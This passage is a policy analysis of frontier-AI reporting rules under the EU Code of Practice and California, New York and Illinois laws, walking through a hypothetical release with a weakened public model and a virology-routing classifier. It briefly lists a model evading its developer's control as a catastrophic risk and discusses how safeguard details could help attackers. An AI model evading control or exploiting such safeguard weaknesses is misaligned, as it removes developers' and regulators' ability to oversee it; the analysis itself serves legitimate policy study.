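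After the release, the developer must give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. It doesn't have to give them access to a stronger version that it keeps for its own staff.

### What the AI Office gets and what the public gets

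Developers must send the Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the day the model goes on sale. They can redact the report only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send its justification for the release straight away. The AI Act requires the AI Office to keep the information confidential.

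The Code requires developers to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe the main results and safeguards at a high level, but the developer can leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The summary doesn't have to identify the model version behind each result or mark where the developer has removed something, and the Code sets no date for publication.

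A developer must update its report when a change seriously undermines the case for the model's safety. If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. Its text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

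These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways. These include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

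New York passed the RAISE Act and then rewrote it to resemble California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul thought the original imposed broad duties without being specific enough. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In California, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The report gives basic facts, including the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. New York also requires a report by the time of release (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). In both states, a system card can serve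 as the report if it contains the required information.

No part of SB 53, including this list, sets a standard for elicitation. A large developer summarises the assessments that its own framework calls for, so its report can meet the law even if those tests are weak.

**Redactions.** A Californian developer can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This is better for readers than the EU's summary, because readers of the summary may not know that anything is missing. New York permits redactions on similar grounds.

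**False or misleading statements.** SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. The ban also covers large developers' false or misleading claims about following their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York replaced much of its law's original text with California's, so its rule is probably similar. The EU chapter has no separate ban on misleading the public, but it calls for enough evidence for the AI Office to detect a misleading report.

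Both states require a new transparency report after a developer substantially modifies a model. In California, each large developer's framework describes how the company decides what counts as substantial. Two companies could therefore make the same change and only one would have to report it.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It mostly matches the other two states' laws but adds an audit requirement. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), each large developer must hire an independent auditor from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but law firms' accounts differ on which duties start then. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the signing,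 gives 2028 as the starting year for both the transparency reports and the audits.

The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor judges whether the company substantially complies with the Act and whether its internal controls work. A summary of the findings and a redacted audit report are then made public. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive copies within 30 days.

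Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting safety processes to proving that they operate. California and New York also considered requiring audits. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a draft of SB 53 that required annual audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. New York also dropped its audit requirement, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports.

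This kind of audit checks whether the company did what it promised. It could reveal that the company skipped a test its framework required, but is less likely to reveal that a required test was too easy unless the auditor also questions the framework.

### One release under all four sets of rules

Suppose that in March 2028 a company finishes testing a model that is very good at virology and AI research. The company's researchers start using this version. Before selling the model, the company trains it to be worse at AI research, much as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.2, and adds a classifier that sends virology questions to an older model. The company has signed the EU Code, operates in all three states and is large enough for every duty to apply.

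| Rules | Strong internal version | Weaker released version | Recipient and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Test results, elicitation methods and its use inside the company | Test results, safeguards and differences from the internal version | Full report to the AI Office by release; public summary with no fixed date |
| California's SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Intended uses, general restrictions and summaries of risk assessments | Internal-use summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months; the rest to the public by release |
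| New York's RAISE Act | How the company manages the risks of internal use, in its published framework | Release date, intended uses and other basic facts | Public, with the transparency report due by release |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Any part of its handling that the audit of the framework covers | Summaries of risk assessments, then an annual audit | Summaries to the public by release; audit findings to the public and two state offices |

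The EU report has to include the internal version because the Code covers versions in "use" and defines use to include the developer's own. The AI Office should also be able to see that the released version is worse at AI research, since the Code lists the ability to automate such research as a source of systemic risk. It is less clear whether the company must say that it caused the difference on purpose. The report has to describe every safety measure, but a company that weakened the skill to hold back its competitors could argue that doing so wasn't a safety measure. It would then have to give only a high-level description of its training method.

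The company has to list the classifier among its safeguards, along with the classifier's limitations. The list of topics the model refuses might still omit virology, because the older model answers virology questions. The Code also has no test for when two versions differ enough to count as different models. If the internal version split off early in training, the company might claim that this version belongs in a separate report.

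California would treat the two versions differently. The internal version needs no public report, because the company hasn't deployed it, and lending it to outside testers doesn't count as deployment. The company would send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of any internal-use assessment. AI research isn't on the list of catastrophic risks, so the company could omit from both documents that it deliberately weakened that skill, unless it thought the skill might contribute to a listed risk, such as a loss of control.

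SB 53 also doesn't specify which version of the model the published results must come from. If the company reported only the virology score with the classifier switched on and presented it as the limit of the model's ability, it could break the ban on misleading statements. SB 53 would probably allow the opposite mistake, in which a company advertises the internal version's excellent AI research scores under the released model's name. That would mislead buyers about quality, which is a matter for consumer law.

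New York's rules leave similar questions open, but its financial regulator can settle some of them. MultiState reports that the regulator may add reporting or publication duties. In Illinois, the auditor could ask to see how the company tested both versions and whether the testing followed its framework. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable so that the company's claims are easier to verify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

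Suppose that in June the company makes the classifier much stricter, and it begins to reroute ordinary questions about vaccines. Users get worse answers, but the model has become safer, so the safety case in the EU report still holds. The company might also be able to skip its six-monthly update, which isn't required if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (roughly, its tools and the ways people can use it) haven't changed. In California the company would apply its own definition of a substantial modification. A safeguard can therefore become far too strict without any of these duties clearly applying.

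### Reporting in confidence or in public

A complete Model Report would help an attacker because it contains the system prompt, the limitations of each safeguard and a comparison showing how much an attacker would gain by defeating the safeguards. It would also help competitors because it describes training methods and the techniques the developer plans to use over the next six months. California's legislature gave a related reason for exempting internal-use assessments, incident reports and employees' warnings from the state's public records law, saying that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

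Confidentiality may also give the regulator better information, because a developer that expects rivals and journalists to read its report has a reason to test less or write vaguely. This is hard to prove, but the EU's demands for random samples and for results from model versions without safeguards would be very difficult to meet in a public document.

In the same Californian law, the legislature made a case for publication, finding that developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public and that openness supports accountability and competition. Outsiders also cannot check what developers keep confidential. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) used what eight developers had published to compare them with the Code's elicitation standard. Such a comparison could underrate a developer whose excellent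 tests are confidential, or overrate one whose confident summary conceals poor tests.

The strongest evidence for publishing reports may be the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic made visible after researchers read about them in the system card. If Anthropic had described the limits only to a regulator concerned with catastrophic risk, the regulator might well have seen no reason to object, since weaker help with building AI systems doesn't make a biological attack more likely.

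Much of what users need is less sensitive, such as which version produced each score, whether the safeguards were on and which broad subjects go to a weaker model. Developers have a much stronger case for withholding the classifier's known weaknesses and detailed results on weapons. California's rule that developers must explain their redactions is a reasonable way to separate the two kinds of information, and the EU could apply it to the public summary with little extra work.

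### Notice when an answer changes

Neither the EU chapter nor SB 53 requires a developer to tell a user when it alters an answer. The law firms' accounts of the New York and Illinois Acts don't mention such a duty either. The closest provision in the American laws is the published list of "generally applicable restrictions", which wouldn't identify the affected answers. The Illinois Act includes this list too, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

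The EU chapter even includes training a model to "provide unhelpful responses" in its examples of safety measures, and doesn't require that the user be told. A developer could therefore describe a silently weakened answer to the AI Office in full, tell the user nothing, and still comply with the chapter. The chapter also suggests that developers monitor their models by collecting feedback from users, but users can't report a change they don't know about.
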